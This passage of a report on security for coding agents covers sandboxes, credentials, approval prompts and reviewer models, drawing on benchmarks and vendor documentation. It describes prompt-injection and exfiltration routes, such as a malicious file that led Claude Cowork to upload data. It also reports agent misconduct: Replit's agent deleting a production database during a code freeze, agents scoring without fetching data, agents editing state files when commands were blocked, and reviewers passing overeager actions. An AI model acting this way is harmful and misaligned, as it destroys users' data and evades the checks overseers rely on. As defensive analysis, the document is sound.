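Even the strongest isolation has this limit. Suppose the documentation agent works in a virtual machine that holds only the documentation site's token. It changes a build script, which a developer then runs on a laptop that holds the payment service's token. The virtual machine has worked as designed, but the script can now use the developer's permissions. In Miller's terms, the virtual machine limited the agent's permissions but not all of its authority.

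The company can reduce this risk by running the builds in isolation too. Pi's documentation suggests giving the agent read-only access to the host's files, or copying files into and out of the isolated environment. Copying creates a point for review, but it slows down a developer who wants to see each edit as it happens.

#### Approved destinations that receive data

An agent can also leak data through an approved network destination. A third party reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could lead Claude Cowork to upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work, was on the approved list.

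The network boundary failed because the proxy checked where data was going but not whose account would receive it. Anthropic changed the proxy to accept only requests with the session's own token. The company now thinks of each approved domain as a "capability grant", because approving a domain allows everything an agent can do there.

The same problem affects ordinary development. An agent may need access to GitHub to download a package, but users can also publish text there. Claude Code's built-in proxy checks the host name but does not inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that approving a broad domain such as github.com can let data out, and suggests that organizations with stricter requirements use a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic.

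Claude Code's web version has a narrower control for Git. A separate proxy checks each Git request before attaching the real GitHub token. For example, it makes sure that the agent pushes only to its assigned branch. This works because the proxy can parse Git requests, so any other service restricted this closely would need a comparable check of its own.

Anthropic also found that the standard components in its products, such as the software that runs virtual machines, were dependable, but its own proxy failed. A company that writes its own network filter should therefore test that filter at least as carefully as the sandbox around it.

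### What restrictions cost: Boundary-Bench

Restrictions can also stop an agent from doing legitimate work. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens and with what consequences. Its August 2026 benchmark, Boundary-Bench, applies security policies to the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which agents use a command line for jobs such as compiling programs and setting up servers.

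The researchers compared three policy levels:

| Level | User account | Files | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Administrator | Writable | Unrestricted |
| Ordinary user | No administrator rights | No added restrictions | Unrestricted |
| Strict | No administrator rights, with further privileges removed | Writable only in the project folder and a few others | 205 approved domains |

They based the strict level on security controls published by NIST, the US standards agency. They tested 12 combinations of model and harness and ran every task three times at each level, for a total of 9,612 scored runs. The agents received no description of the policy and saw an ordinary error message if they tried something it forbade.

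The table compares the open and strict levels. The study's ranges are a 7.1 to 18.3 percentage point drop in success and a 16.0% to 167.3% rise in cost. The other changes follow from its published success rates and costs.

| Model and harness | Success, open | Success, strict | Loss in points | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% | 74.9% | 7.1 | 167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 83.9% | 74.2% | 9.7 | 29.2% |
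| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 79.0% | 67.8% | 11.2 | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 74.9% | 63.3% | 11.6 | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 77.5% | 65.2% | 12.3 | 34.8% |
| MiniMax M3 in Terminus-2 | 59.6% | 44.2% | 15.4 | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex | 79.0% | 63.3% | 15.7 | 23.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Max in Terminus-2 | 56.9% | 40.4% | 16.5 | 34.4% |
| GLM-5.2 in Terminus-2 | 73.4% | 55.8% | 17.6 | 30.8% |
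| Kimi K3 in Terminus-2 | 72.3% | 54.7% | 17.6 | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% | 53.9% | 18.0 | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 73.4% | 55.1% | 18.3 | 21.4% |

All 12 pairs became less successful and more expensive. Most of the drop in success came from removing administrator rights. The average success rate fell from about 74% at the open level to 61% for an ordinary user, and then to 59% under the strict policy.

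#### Impossible tasks and harder ones

The strict policy made seven tasks impossible. Six required the agent to put files in system folders that were now read-only, and the seventh required a file from a website that was not on the approved list. In 13 runs of the seventh task, the agent still passed by giving the expected number without obtaining the data, which is a flaw in the benchmark's scoring.

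On the other 82 tasks, the loss ranged from 2.4 points for Grok 4.5 to 13.5 for Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers had confirmed that each of these tasks was still possible, and they divided them into two groups:

- For 50 tasks, the benchmark's own solution still worked under the strict policy. The agents' success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%, and the average cost was 1.14 times as high as at the open level.
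- For 32 tasks, the researchers had to write a new solution that complied with the policy. The agents' success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and the average cost was 2.59 times as high.

The overall losses are slightly overstated because some automatic checks looked for a program only in its usual location. When the researchers broadened the checks for five tasks, the strict-level success rate rose from 0% to 80.6% on one and from 0% to 19.4% on another, and stayed the same on the other three.

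#### What agents did when the policy blocked them

Agents seldom gave up. On the 82 possible tasks, the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. The share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that ended with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%.

Two tasks were examined more closely, with each run 100 times at both the open and strict levels using GPT-5.6 Luna. The median cost of both tasks roughly tripled from the open level to the strict one. Success stayed at 84% on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other. Nearly all of the extra cost came from workarounds, in which the agent rebuilt tools from source code or found substitute data.

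These workarounds might create new supply-chain risks, because an agent that cannot install the usual package may look for an unfamiliar replacement on an approved site. The study did not measure this, but a company could test for it by recording what its agents install under each policy.

#### What the cost means for adoption

The cost increases are large in percentage terms but small in dollars. Grok 4.5 had the largest percentage increase, with its average cost rising from about $0.52 to $1.39 per task. Failed tasks probably cost the company more, because a developer then has to finish the work or discover that the agent's solution is wrong.

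The company might also lose less than the study suggests. Terminal-Bench normally lets agents change their environment freely, and many of its tasks involve installing or configuring software, which an agent that edits documentation pages needs to do less often. If the agent already runs under a developer's ordinary account, the company has also already accepted the restriction that caused most of the loss in the study.

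However, the strict policy was not designed to keep data secret. Agents could still read files throughout the environment, and the approved domains included GitHub and several large cloud services. A policy that also blocked those routes might interfere more with the agents' work. Davidovich and colleagues measured how their policies affected that work but did not test how well the policies prevent attacks.

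The choice of model also depends on the policy. Under the strict policy, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same success rate, but Grok cost about twice as much. Small differences may be due to chance, since each pairing of model and harness attempted each task only three times. The harness also matters, as GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate at the open level was 71.9% in Codex but 34.5% in Grok Build. A company should therefore test the combination it plans to use.

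Developers who see their agents fail will be tempted to approve more domains or switch the sandbox off. The company can reduce this temptation by preinstalling the necessary tools and packages in the agent's environment, so that the agent doesn't need administrator rights or access to many download sites.

The company can also find likely problems before any agent starts work. Davidovich and colleagues found that a task's known solution was a good guide to whether agents would struggle under the strict policy. The company could take documentation and dashboard tasks its developers have already completed and repeat the solutions inside the planned sandbox. If a solution fails because a build tool is missing, the company can add the tool. If it fails because the task needs the payment service's network or files, the task probably does not belong on the low-stakes side of the boundary.

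## Least privilege for tools, tokens and credentials

An agent can do serious harm without leaving its sandbox. Suppose the dashboard agent works in a well-configured virtual machine and holds the dashboard's deployment token, which also covers the sales export. The agent could replace the whole export with one request to an approved destination, and the deployment service would accept it because the token is valid. The fifth premise therefore also depends on which credentials the agent can use and what each one permits.

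### Least privilege

The rule of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Three of the paper's other principles also matter for coding agents:

- The default is no access, and somebody has to grant each permission.
- The system checks every access to every object.
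- A protection mechanism that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key.

*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan et al., 2026) argues that coding agents routinely reverse the default of least privilege. Once installed, an agent has its user's access to files, credentials and the network, and then reads text from strangers.

A developer works on many tasks over several years, so their logins might cover every repository they have worked on, a cloud account and a production database. An agent that fixes a style sheet needs access to one repository for perhaps twenty minutes. If it runs under the developer's account, it gets all the other access too.

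Hegelich and colleagues cite a report that in late 2026 a defence contractor connected a personal coding agent with administrator credentials to the Pentagon's unclassified network. The agent had the same access as the administrator. It ran there for two months and sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website.

### The confused deputy

Inherited credentials cause a further problem when an agent takes instructions from more than one source. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, illustrates it with a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computing time. *Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, breaks the story down as follows:

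1. The compiler recorded each user's computing time in a billing file. It had permission to write to that file, and ordinary users did not.
2. Users could name a file where the compiler would put debugging information.
3. A user named the billing file.
4. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to the billing file. It could, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The access check worked correctly. The compiler had some authority from the user and some from the administrator, and in Hardy's words it "has no way to keep them apart".

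Hardy's remedy is the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access a particular object. If users had been required to give the compiler a ticket for the debugging file instead of its name, they could not have misdirected it to the billing file, because they had no ticket for that file.

A customer who writes a complaint is like the compiler's user. The customer cannot read the company's private repositories but can mention one. If the agent acts on the complaint, GitHub checks the agent's token and allows the access, as it did in the GitLost demonstration.

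The remedy only partly works for agents. A complaint is plain text with no tickets attached, so the agent has to use its own. If the agent holds a ticket for the payment repository while it reads the complaint, the text can still lead it to use that ticket. The company therefore has to control which credentials an agent can use while it handles text from outsiders.

### The Replit database deletion

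The deletion of Replit's production database in July 2025, described earlier, is a harder case for access control because it happened without an outsider confusing the agent. The agent's credentials allowed the destructive commands, so the database ran them. A sandbox would not have helped either if the agent's work required a connection to that database.

The deletion happened during a code freeze, but the freeze was only an instruction to change nothing. The agent's credentials still permitted the same actions as before.

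Replit responded by separating development and production databases and adding a planning mode. The separation is the stronger measure. If an agent has credentials only for the development database, a mistaken deletion destroys only development data, however badly the model has misunderstood its task. The planning mode prevents changes only while it is switched on.

Separation does not cover tasks that have to change production, such as altering the structure of a live database. For those, the company could use a credential that cannot delete whole tables, require a second person's approval, and keep backups that the agent's credential cannot reach, which PocketOS lacked.

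### Three designs that withhold credentials

Vendors that run agents on their own servers can decide which credentials enter the agent's environment. GitHub, OpenAI and Anthropic have each described a different way of doing this.

#### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub runs these agents inside GitHub Actions, its CI system. In an ordinary Actions job, all the programs share one trust domain, and an agent could find tokens in environment variables and configuration files. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that the company designed Agentic Workflows on the assumption that an agent will try to misuse whatever it can access. The process has six steps:

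1. A compiler turns the team's workflow into a pipeline with fixed stages and permissions. In strict mode, which is the default, it rejects a workflow that gives the agent write permissions.
2. The agent starts in a container with read-only access to GitHub. Other containers hold the tokens for the model provider and the MCP servers, and forward the agent's requests.
3. When the agent wants to open a pull request or post a comment, it records the request. Nothing changes on GitHub yet.
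4. After the agent exits, a separate job asks a model to look for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations in the recorded requests. If the model finds any, the workflow stops.
5. Ordinary code then checks whether the team has allowed each kind of change and how many the agent may make, for example three pull requests. It also removes secrets and unapproved links.
6. Jobs with narrow write permissions make the changes. A job that creates issues, for instance, does not need permission to change code.

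This design also addresses one part of Hardy's problem, in which the user chose the file that the compiler wrote to. Under GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), an agent can choose which issue to comment on only if the team explicitly allows any target. Otherwise, the privileged job takes the issue from the event that started the workflow or from the team's configuration.

GitHub's stated aim was to give agents no access to secrets, but the specification lets the agent hold a read-only token. GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns that the proxy holding the model provider's token does not check which program in the agent's container is calling it. Malicious code in that container could therefore use the model service without seeing the token.

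Coding agents need compilers and other installed programs, so GitHub lets them see much of the virtual machine's file system and hides selected paths. An agent could still read a secret stored on a path that GitHub overlooked.

The agent's read access limits what it could disclose, and the write jobs' tokens limit what it could change. GitHub acknowledges that its staged process does not protect against badly allocated permissions. It also warns that an agent may still produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits. For example, a pull request with a wrong rounding rule for the currency formatter could pass every check, since it contains no secret and looks like an ordinary edit.

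#### Codex cloud

Codex cloud separates secrets from the agent by time. According to OpenAI, each task runs in a container that OpenAI manages, in two phases:

1. During setup, the container can use the network and any secrets the company has configured, for example to install packages from a private store.
2. The system removes the secrets.
3. The agent starts work, without network access unless the company has enabled it.

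A customer complaint therefore cannot lead the agent to disclose the package store's token, as long as setup has not left a copy in a file. But setup may run other people's code, and a malicious package's installation script would run while both the secrets and the network are available. The agent can also influence a later setup by adding a package to the project's dependency list, if someone merges the change. Setup secrets should therefore give as little access as possible, such as a token that can only download packages.

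The arrangement also prevents some useful work. For example, an agent cannot run a test that logs in to another service if the password is removed before the agent starts.

Removing these secrets does not affect Codex's connection to GitHub, which it needs to fetch the code and propose changes. Codex tasks can involve only the repositories that the credential behind that connection can access. The company should authorize the credential for the documentation site and the dashboard, but not the payment service.

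#### Claude Code on the web

In Claude Code's web version, the proxy described in the previous section checks each Git request, including the branch it targets, before attaching the real GitHub token. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that Git runs inside the sandbox and authenticates to the proxy with a credential made for that purpose. The real token never enters the sandbox, and neither do signing keys, which developers use to prove who made a commit. Code that takes over the sandbox can therefore steal only the proxy credential.

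If the proxy wrongly approves a request, GitHub will still allow anything the real token permits. A narrow token therefore protects the company even if the proxy has a flaw, as Anthropic's network proxy for Claude Cowork did. The branch check applies to writes, so the company cannot rely on it to stop the agent from reading other repositories.

#### What the three designs have in common

| Design | What the agent can use | What stays away from the agent | What sets the outer limit |
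|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Read access, and a way to request certain changes | Write tokens, and tokens for the model provider and MCP servers | The agent's read credential and the write jobs' tokens |
| Codex cloud | The project and whatever setup installed | Secrets used during setup | The credential for the GitHub connection |
| Claude Code on the web | A credential for the Git proxy | The real GitHub token and signing keys | The GitHub token that the proxy attaches |

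All three make credentials harder to steal, which matters because stolen publishing credentials let attackers spread malicious packages. But an agent may be able to misuse a credential it cannot see. If a proxy had attached the production password to every request from Replit's agent, the deletion would still have succeeded unless the proxy also refused deletions.

Hiding the dashboard's deployment token from the agent would not be enough either. The company needs a token that the deployment service accepts only for the dashboard.

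### Testing whether a permission is necessary

A company can narrow an agent's permissions only if it knows which ones the agent's tasks require. Instruction files can make this harder to determine. For example, AGENTS.md may include an instruction to contact an outside service, and a developer may allow the connection because they assume the project needs it.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, test such requests by removing one permission at a time. In their example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, while the repository's instructions also tell it to upload a file to an outside server. The test works as follows:

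1. A language model translates the instructions into a list of permissions. The upload requires three: reading the file, running the transfer program and connecting to the server.
2. The agent does the task in a sandbox with all the requested permissions.
3. The agent repeats the task from the same starting point with one permission missing. The instructions stay the same, so the agent still sees the request to upload the file.
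4. The same tests check the code from both runs.
5. The process repeats for each remaining permission. Testing *n* permissions takes *n* + 1 runs, because all the comparisons share the run with full permissions.

Aletheia classes a permission *p* as unnecessary for the task if three conditions hold:

- the code from the full run passes the tests
- the code from the run without *p* passes the tests
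- the sandbox without *p* allows strictly less than the full one.

The third condition is necessary because permissions can overlap. If the agent has permission to read a whole folder, it can still read a file in that folder after its separate permission for that file is removed, so a successful run doesn't show whether the agent needs the file.

Shi and colleagues tested Aletheia on 314 instruction files with planted attacks and 85 harmless ones, 80 of which came from real repositories. It flagged all 314 attacks and 3 of the harmless files. Testing a harmless file took an average of 44.35 seconds and cost $0.22.

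These results are weak evidence of performance on varied work, because every run used the same renaming task and the same model, GPT-5.5. Renaming a function needs almost no access, so an unrelated upload is easy to identify as unnecessary. The low number of false alarms is more surprising, because real instruction files often include steps that a renaming task does not need. False alarms may have been rare because the sandbox always allowed ordinary development tools, and Aletheia cannot flag a permission that the sandbox grants anyway.

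The result also holds only for the task tested. An instruction to publish a preview of the documentation site would be unnecessary for fixing a typo but essential for a design review. A failed run does not prove that a permission is necessary, since the agent may have failed for another reason. Two permissions may each be unnecessary only because the other is available, so the company could not safely remove every flagged permission at once.

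### Permission tiers

Testing each task separately takes time, so an organization may prefer a few standard levels of access. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, proposes five:

| Tier | Intended work | Files | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Exploration and review | Read and search | No |
| Scribe | Documentation and scanning | Read, and write in declared folders | No |
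| Operations | Git, CI and deployment | Read and write | Yes |
| Specialist | Coding and analysis | Read and write | Yes |
| Orchestrator | Coordinating other agents | Unrestricted | Yes |

Each agent has a written definition that lists its tier and requested tools. Madatha's software blocks the installation of any definition that lists tools outside the agent's tier. In a test, it rejected all 15 definitions with excessive permissions. Madatha stresses that these were constructed violations, so the test shows that the check works but not that it prevents real incidents.

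Enforcement after installation depends on the harness. According to Madatha, Claude Code enforces an agent's list of tools when a session starts, while Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro enforce little or nothing at the level of the agent's definition. Codex's separate sandbox and administrator requirements still apply.

An agent's tier does not indicate how much harm it could do. The documentation agent can be a scribe if it only edits text, but if it also has to build the site and run the tests, it needs a command line and becomes a specialist, the same tier as an agent that works on the payment service. The difference in risk between those two agents depends on their credentials, which the tiers do not describe.

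Few public projects seem to declare agents' permissions. Madatha examined 6,145 agent configuration files and found declared permissions in 31, or 0.5%, compared with 33% of 24,436 GitHub pipeline files. The 0.5% figure is rough because agents' configuration formats vary and the search software made mistakes, and projects may also set permissions elsewhere. In the same survey, 318 of 10,008 repositories had text resembling a credential in their configuration files, but nobody checked whether the credentials were real.

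### Permissions that expire

Tiers and most tokens give an agent the same access for the whole task, even if it needs some of that access for only a few minutes. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes Portico, a program between the model and its tools that can grant access temporarily. Someone first writes a contract for the task. It lists what the agent may use at the start, what it may request later, what it may never use, and which events end a temporary grant.

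In one example, an agent has to add a time limit to a program's API file and pass it on to a second file:

1. The agent starts with access to the API file and its tests.
2. It tries to read some packaging notes. Portico refuses, because the contract does not allow them.
3. It requests the second file. The contract permits this, so Portico issues a handle, a temporary ticket for that file.
4. The agent uses the handle to read and edit the file.
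5. The tests pass, and Portico cancels the handle.
6. The agent tries to use the handle again, and Portico refuses.

Portico runs the tests itself, and the agent's statement that it has finished or needs more time does not affect the grant. Like Hardy's capabilities, a handle covers a particular object. It also stops working once the reason for it has passed.

#### What the experiments found

One experiment used 37 coding tasks that required access beyond the starting set. Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small open model, attempted each task five times:

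| Access | Tasks completed | Runs that stayed within the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Starting access only | 21% | 100% |
| Starting access plus temporary grants | 87% | 100% |
| Full access throughout | 97% | 92% |

Temporary grants allowed most of the work that fixed narrow access had prevented. The perfect scores in the last column are less impressive than they look, because the same contract determined both what Portico blocked and what counted as a violation.

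Santos-Grueiro also compared Portico with a version that issued the same grants at the same moments but never cancelled them. In ten runs, both versions completed the task. When the agent later tried to reuse its old access, Portico blocked all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. The tests confirm that cancellation works as designed, but they don't measure how often an agent would try to reuse old access in normal work, or how much harm that would do.

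On 14 tasks in real Python projects, such as Flask and Requests, agents completed every task without breaking the contract under every access arrangement tested, including full access. Temporary grants may therefore help little when nothing in the repository tempts or misleads the agent. In a further set of runs, agents completed only 31 of 42 tasks with expiring grants, but all 42 when the grants lasted for the whole task. Some contracts ended access too early or gave the agent no way to regain it.

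### Whether anyone can know a task's needs in advance

Developers often discover what a task requires only while doing it. A wrong total on the dashboard, for example, may come from the chart module, the currency formatter or the sales export. If the company grants only the access it expects the agent to need, many tasks will fail. The 21% success rate with starting access alone supports this objection, as do the losses under strict policies in Boundary-Bench.

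Granting access step by step is a good response, but someone still has to anticipate what the agent might need. Portico could approve the second file in the example because the contract's author had listed it as something the agent might request. Eight templates reproduced the structure of 35 of 36 contracts that Santos-Grueiro set aside for testing, so contracts for similar tasks may be fairly predictable. Nobody has measured how long contracts take to write or how often they omit something a real task needs.

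Temporary grants work better for permissions to write, deploy or delete than for permissions to read. Once Portico cancels a handle, the agent can no longer edit the file, but the text it has already read stays in its prompt. Temporary permission to read the customer list therefore exposes the list for the rest of the session, so secrets need protection before the agent reads them.

To limit the blast radius, the company needs only an upper bound on an agent's permissions, not an exact list. It may not know which dashboard files a bug fix will involve, but it can be confident that the fix does not require the payment service's deployment token. It can keep such credentials away from these agents, let them read and edit the dashboard freely, and use temporary grants for actions that are hard to undo. During a code freeze, the company could then revoke every grant to change production, so the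 freeze would no longer depend on the agent obeying it.

Some requests will still fall outside any contract. If the company refuses them automatically, a developer has to finish the work. If it lets a person approve them, the limit on the agent's access depends on how carefully that person reads each request.

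## Approval prompts, permission rules and reviewer models

Suppose a developer asks the dashboard agent to delete the old previews, which are temporary copies of the dashboard that colleagues open to check a change. The agent finds a folder of previews in the company's cloud storage and proposes a command that would delete everything in it, including some previews that belong to the payment team. The agent's token covers the whole folder, so the storage service would accept the command.

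The outcome now depends on the decision to allow or block an action, which is the last part of the fifth premise. Harnesses leave that decision to some combination of permission rules, a person who answers approval prompts, and a reviewer model that replaces the person.

### How people answer approval prompts

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic. Most commands are harmless, so this does not prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge.

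A prompt for a single command gives users much less information. It typically shows a short description, the command itself and a few possible answers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in production show only the raw command on one line, the format that gives users the least information. Someone who approves a set-up script approves everything inside it, usually without seeing the contents.

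*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weak user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. The user had let the agent act without asking in 80 reports, and the prompt did not make the command's effects clear in 31. Since every report involved damage, the study cannot show how often an approval leads to damage.

Developers who review code carefully may still approve an agent's actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than the others, possibly because they use agents more heavily. The respondents were volunteers and may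 not be typical, but the result matters for the company because a deletion in cloud storage does not appear in the pull request, however carefully a developer reviews it.

People also review prompts less carefully over time, which researchers call approval fatigue. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect fatigue more than trust in the agent.

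Many users respond by turning the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. In June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands. Many of these rules covered an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives, so they allowed almost anything.

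*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One configuration file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no checks.

### What permission rules can hold

Claude Code first checks rules that deny an action, then rules that require a person's approval, then rules that allow it, and applies the first rule that matches. A narrow rule that allows one kind of storage command therefore cannot override a broad rule that denies all storage commands.

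According to Anthropic's documentation, when a user approves a command and chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule for the whole repository. In a monorepo, a developer who permanently approves a build command while working on the documentation site has also approved it for later sessions on the payment service.

A more basic limit of shell command rules is that they match a command's text, not its effect. An agent can start the same program in a different way, and a rule written for the usual form will not match. Anthropic states that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program.

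Neither OpenCode nor Hermes has its own operating-system sandbox, and their default rules differ widely. According to Barbaste and colleagues, OpenCode allows every action inside the project unless a rule says otherwise. It prompts the user when an agent tries to work in an outside folder or read a type of file that often holds secrets, or when the agent gets stuck repeating itself. It has no list of dangerous commands and no reviewer model, so the command to delete the previews would probably run without a prompt.

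Hermes refuses actions that match any of twelve patterns, such as erasing a disk or shutting down the machine, even when the user has turned off all approvals. Another 47 patterns count as dangerous but are not on this list. Hermes reads the user's approval setting only once, at startup, so that a malicious add-on cannot turn approvals off partway through a session.

A short list of refusals is easy to check and barely inconveniences ordinary users. But the examples from Hermes concern damage to the machine itself, and no general list could include the payment team's previews.

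### One command through two harnesses

In Claude Code, auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a reviewer model. By November 2026 it was the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, on every plan. The following steps combine several pages of Anthropic's documentation, including its guide to permission modes:

1. Claude Code runs any hooks the company has set up. A hook can refuse the command, but a hook that allows it does not override a rule that denies it or asks a person.
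2. Claude Code compares the command with the permission rules. In auto mode, it ignores rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code.
3. If no rule matches, Claude Code lets read-only actions and edits in the working folder proceed. Deleting the previews is neither, so the command goes to the reviewer model.
4. The reviewer should block it. Mass deletion in cloud storage is on its default list of forbidden actions, and "clear out the old previews" does not name the folder.
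5. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the developer.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person.

The sequence for Codex's Auto-review draws on Barbaste and colleagues and on OpenAI's *Auto-review*:

1. Codex checks its command rules, which can allow a command, forbid it or require approval. Administrators can include sample commands in a rule, and Codex confirms that the rule treats them as intended. Hooks can also block the command.
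2. If no rule settles the matter, the sandbox does. It has no network access by default, so the command cannot reach the cloud storage from inside.
3. The agent asks to run the command outside the sandbox, and the request goes to the reviewer model. If the reviewer times out or gives an unusable answer, Codex does not run the command.
4. If the reviewer approves, the command runs with the additional access.
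5. If the reviewer refuses, Codex tells the agent not to seek the same result by a workaround. Three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn.

When the reviewer in Codex refuses an action, the developer can approve one retry of that exact action. The reviewer also checks the retry and may refuse it again.

Claude Code's and Codex's reviewers differ mainly in how much they have to judge. Claude Code's reviewer considers most shell commands that could change something. Trębacz and colleagues report that in an internal snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

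Codex's design leaves fewer decisions for a model to get wrong. It also prevents the reviewer from catching harm inside the sandbox, such as an agent deleting a developer's unfinished work in the project folder.

### What the reviewer model sees

Claude Code's reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's actions and the text of CLAUDE.md. It does not see the agent's own prose or the results of its tools. Anthropic gives a reason for each omission:

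- *The agent's prose.* An agent might argue that a deletion is safe because the user implicitly approved it. The reviewer should judge what the agent does, without hearing its justification.
- *Tool results.* Web pages, files and command output are where prompt injections enter. If the reviewer never reads them, they cannot mislead it directly.

Anthropic also tested adding both kinds of text, which made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. Withholding the user's messages along with both kinds of text produced the fewest misses, but the reviewer then blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

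If the developer never named a particular preview folder, this omission prevents the reviewer from checking whether the agent found the name in a reliable list or guessed it. Codex's reviewer, by contrast, can read tool results and the agent's visible messages, and it can run its own read-only checks. This gives it more information about the target of an action but exposes it to any hostile text the agent has read.

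When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent treats the first agent's instructions as if they came from the user, so everything in them seems authorized. Claude Code therefore reviews the task before the second agent starts, while it is still clear that an agent chose it, and reviews the work again at the end.

#### Two stages

The reviewer works in two stages to save time and money:

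1. It answers only yes or no to whether it should block the action, and leans towards blocking.
2. If the answer is yes, it considers the same material again and reasons before deciding.

The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged. It therefore reduces needless interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through, as Anthropic's results from March 2026 show:

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic attempts to leak data missed (of 1,000) |
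|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant for the company because it comes from actions that agents actually attempted. But it is based on only about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed.

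In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic could not find a change to the reviewer's instructions that fixed the problem without doing more harm elsewhere.

Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push". The reviewer enforces these by rereading the conversation each time, so a limit disappears if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message that set it. Anthropic recommends using a rule that denies the action when a limit has to hold.

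### Edits that skip the reviewer

Claude Code's reviewer does not check ordinary file edits in the working folder because, according to Anthropic, people can review them later through version control. Whether later review is good enough depends on the second and third premises.

The second premise requires a boundary between projects. If a developer starts Claude Code at the root of a monorepo that contains a payment service, the agent can edit the payment code without the reviewer checking it. If the developer starts it in the documentation directory, an edit to the payment code goes to the reviewer first. By default, auto mode also lets the agent push to any branch, including main, so the later review that Anthropic relies on happens only if the company has branch protection or a rule requiring a person to approve each push.

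The third premise is that files inside the boundary have no effect outside it. Anthropic evidently does not rely on this, because Claude Code keeps a list of protected files and folders, and edits to them go to the reviewer. The list includes Git's data folder, editor settings, development container settings, several package managers' configuration files and Claude Code's own settings.

The list omits some files that can have effects elsewhere, such as build scripts and CI pipeline definitions, so the scheme treats them as ordinary files. The reviewer checks for pipeline changes that would send secrets outside the repository, but only when the agent commits or pushes them. This check doesn't protect a developer who runs an edited build script before then.

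CLAUDE.md is missing too, although the reviewer reads it. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, an instruction in that file such as "never force push" guides both the agent and the reviewer, so a permissive instruction could in principle make both less strict. Claude Code ignores reviewer settings stored in a repository because of the same risk, since someone could add rules that approve their own actions. The company should therefore treat CLAUDE.md as part of its permission settings and require a person to approve changes to it.

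File edits can also have the same effect as a command the reviewer would have blocked. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on simulated operations tasks in spring 2026. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were file edits inside the project. For instance, when the usual clean-up command was unavailable, agents edited the files that recorded the system's state. Counting these edits, 92.9% of the out-of-scope actions in clean-up tasks went ahead.

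### Reviewer models compared with people

Anthropic defends auto mode mainly by arguing that it does better than the person who would otherwise click through the prompts, and two comparisons support this.

#### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic paid 1,053 testers, recruited through a research company, to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

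The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The reviewer model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed only six that testers had refused. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

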